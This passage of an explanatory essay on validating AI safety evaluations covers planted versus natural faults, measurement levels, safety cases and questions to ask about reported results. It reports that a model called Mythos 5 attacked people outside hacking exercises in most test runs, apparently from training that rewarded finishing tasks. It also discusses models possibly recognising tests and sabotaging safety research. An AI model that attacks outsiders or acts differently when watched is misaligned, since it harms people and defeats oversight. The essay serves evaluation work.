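Faults that researchers plant in a model through training may not resemble natural ones. A planted fault might be a narrow habit that is easy to trigger with the right prompt, or it might be harder to find than a natural fault because the researchers tried to hide it. The behavior of Mythos 5 seems to have been closely connected with persistence in completing tasks, which its developers wanted. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its work, whether or not the evidence supported them, though they have only indirect evidence for this. A collection of planted faults might not include a fault like this one.

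This makes Mythos 5 useful, since it has a serious fault that nobody planted. The 100 scenarios detected the fault easily, since the model attacked in 60 per cent of runs, but AISI designed them after the incident to look for this behavior. It would be more informative to run evaluations from before July 2026 on Mythos 5 and count how many it passes. Developers could keep every model that turns out to have a serious fault and use it to check new evaluations of other kinds.

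### Supporting one claim at a time

A test can be valid for one conclusion and not for another, so *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) proposes judging an AI evaluation separately for each claim it is used to support. The idea comes from educational testing, where the psychologist Samuel Messick held that people should validate the inference they draw from a score rather than the test itself. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies his view to the scoring of AI-generated text. Like its validity, a test's severity depends on the claim in question.

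Much can go wrong between a word like "safety" and a number. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels. AISI's scenarios can illustrate them:

1. The background concept is the broad idea, such as whether a model is safe to use for hacking exercises.
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, such as never taking harmful action against anyone outside the exercise.
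3. The measurement instrument is the 100 scenarios, together with the rules for classifying what the model does.
4. The measurements are the classifications of individual runs.

Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers often go straight from the first level to the third, so a reader can't tell what the test leaves out. In this example, writing down the second level makes it obvious that the scenarios don't cover harm to people inside the exercise or attacks during other kinds of work. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack evidence connecting scores to concepts. That criticism is fair when users present a benchmark as a measure of safety in general, but it goes too far when they claim only a low failure rate on prompts of the same kind.

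To justify the larger claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, developers can write a structured argument called a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case as claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. In one version, eliminative argumentation, the writers list the reasons for doubting each claim and try to eliminate them one by one.

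Take the claim that Opus 5.5 rarely attacks outsiders during hacking exercises. AISI's results leave the main doubts in different states:

| Doubt | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The runs ended too early | Eliminated, since none reached the limit on text |
| Practical obstacles prevented attacks | Mostly eliminated, since the model usually cited harm or scope |
| The scorer missed attacks | Open until someone measures how many it misses, since another AI model classified the runs |
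| The model recognized the tests | Open |
| Exercises in real use are different | Open |

This is more informative than a score, because it shows what to investigate next. But eliminating nine out of ten doubts doesn't justify being 90 per cent sure, since the tenth may be the one that matters. The list of doubts may also be incomplete. Adding Savage's "something else" would complete it, but no test could eliminate that entry.

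The argument also applies only to the system the evaluators tested. Lee and colleagues note that many applications rely on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. After an update, the old evidence may no longer apply, even if the application hasn't changed.

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 and reported that neither had spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It added that this did not show the models would never do so, because they might have behaved differently if they knew they were being evaluated, and because the tests covered only a limited number of scenarios.

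### Questions to ask about a reported pass

Most published results leave out some of the information that a reader needs to judge them. These questions identify what is missing:

1. What exactly is the claim, and what result would have counted against it?
2. How many independent trials were there, and how many other runs or versions did the developer test?
3. How many known failures did the scorer miss when the testers checked it?
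4. In how many trials did the system refuse the task, run out of time or meet an obstacle that wouldn't exist in real use?
5. Which interface, tools and languages did the testers use, and which will users have?
6. How often did the system recognize the test, how did the testers measure this, and how often does it make the same judgment about real work?
7. Has anyone run the evaluation on a system known to have the fault, and did that system fail?
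8. Which reasons for doubt remain, and is anyone looking for harms that aren't on the list?
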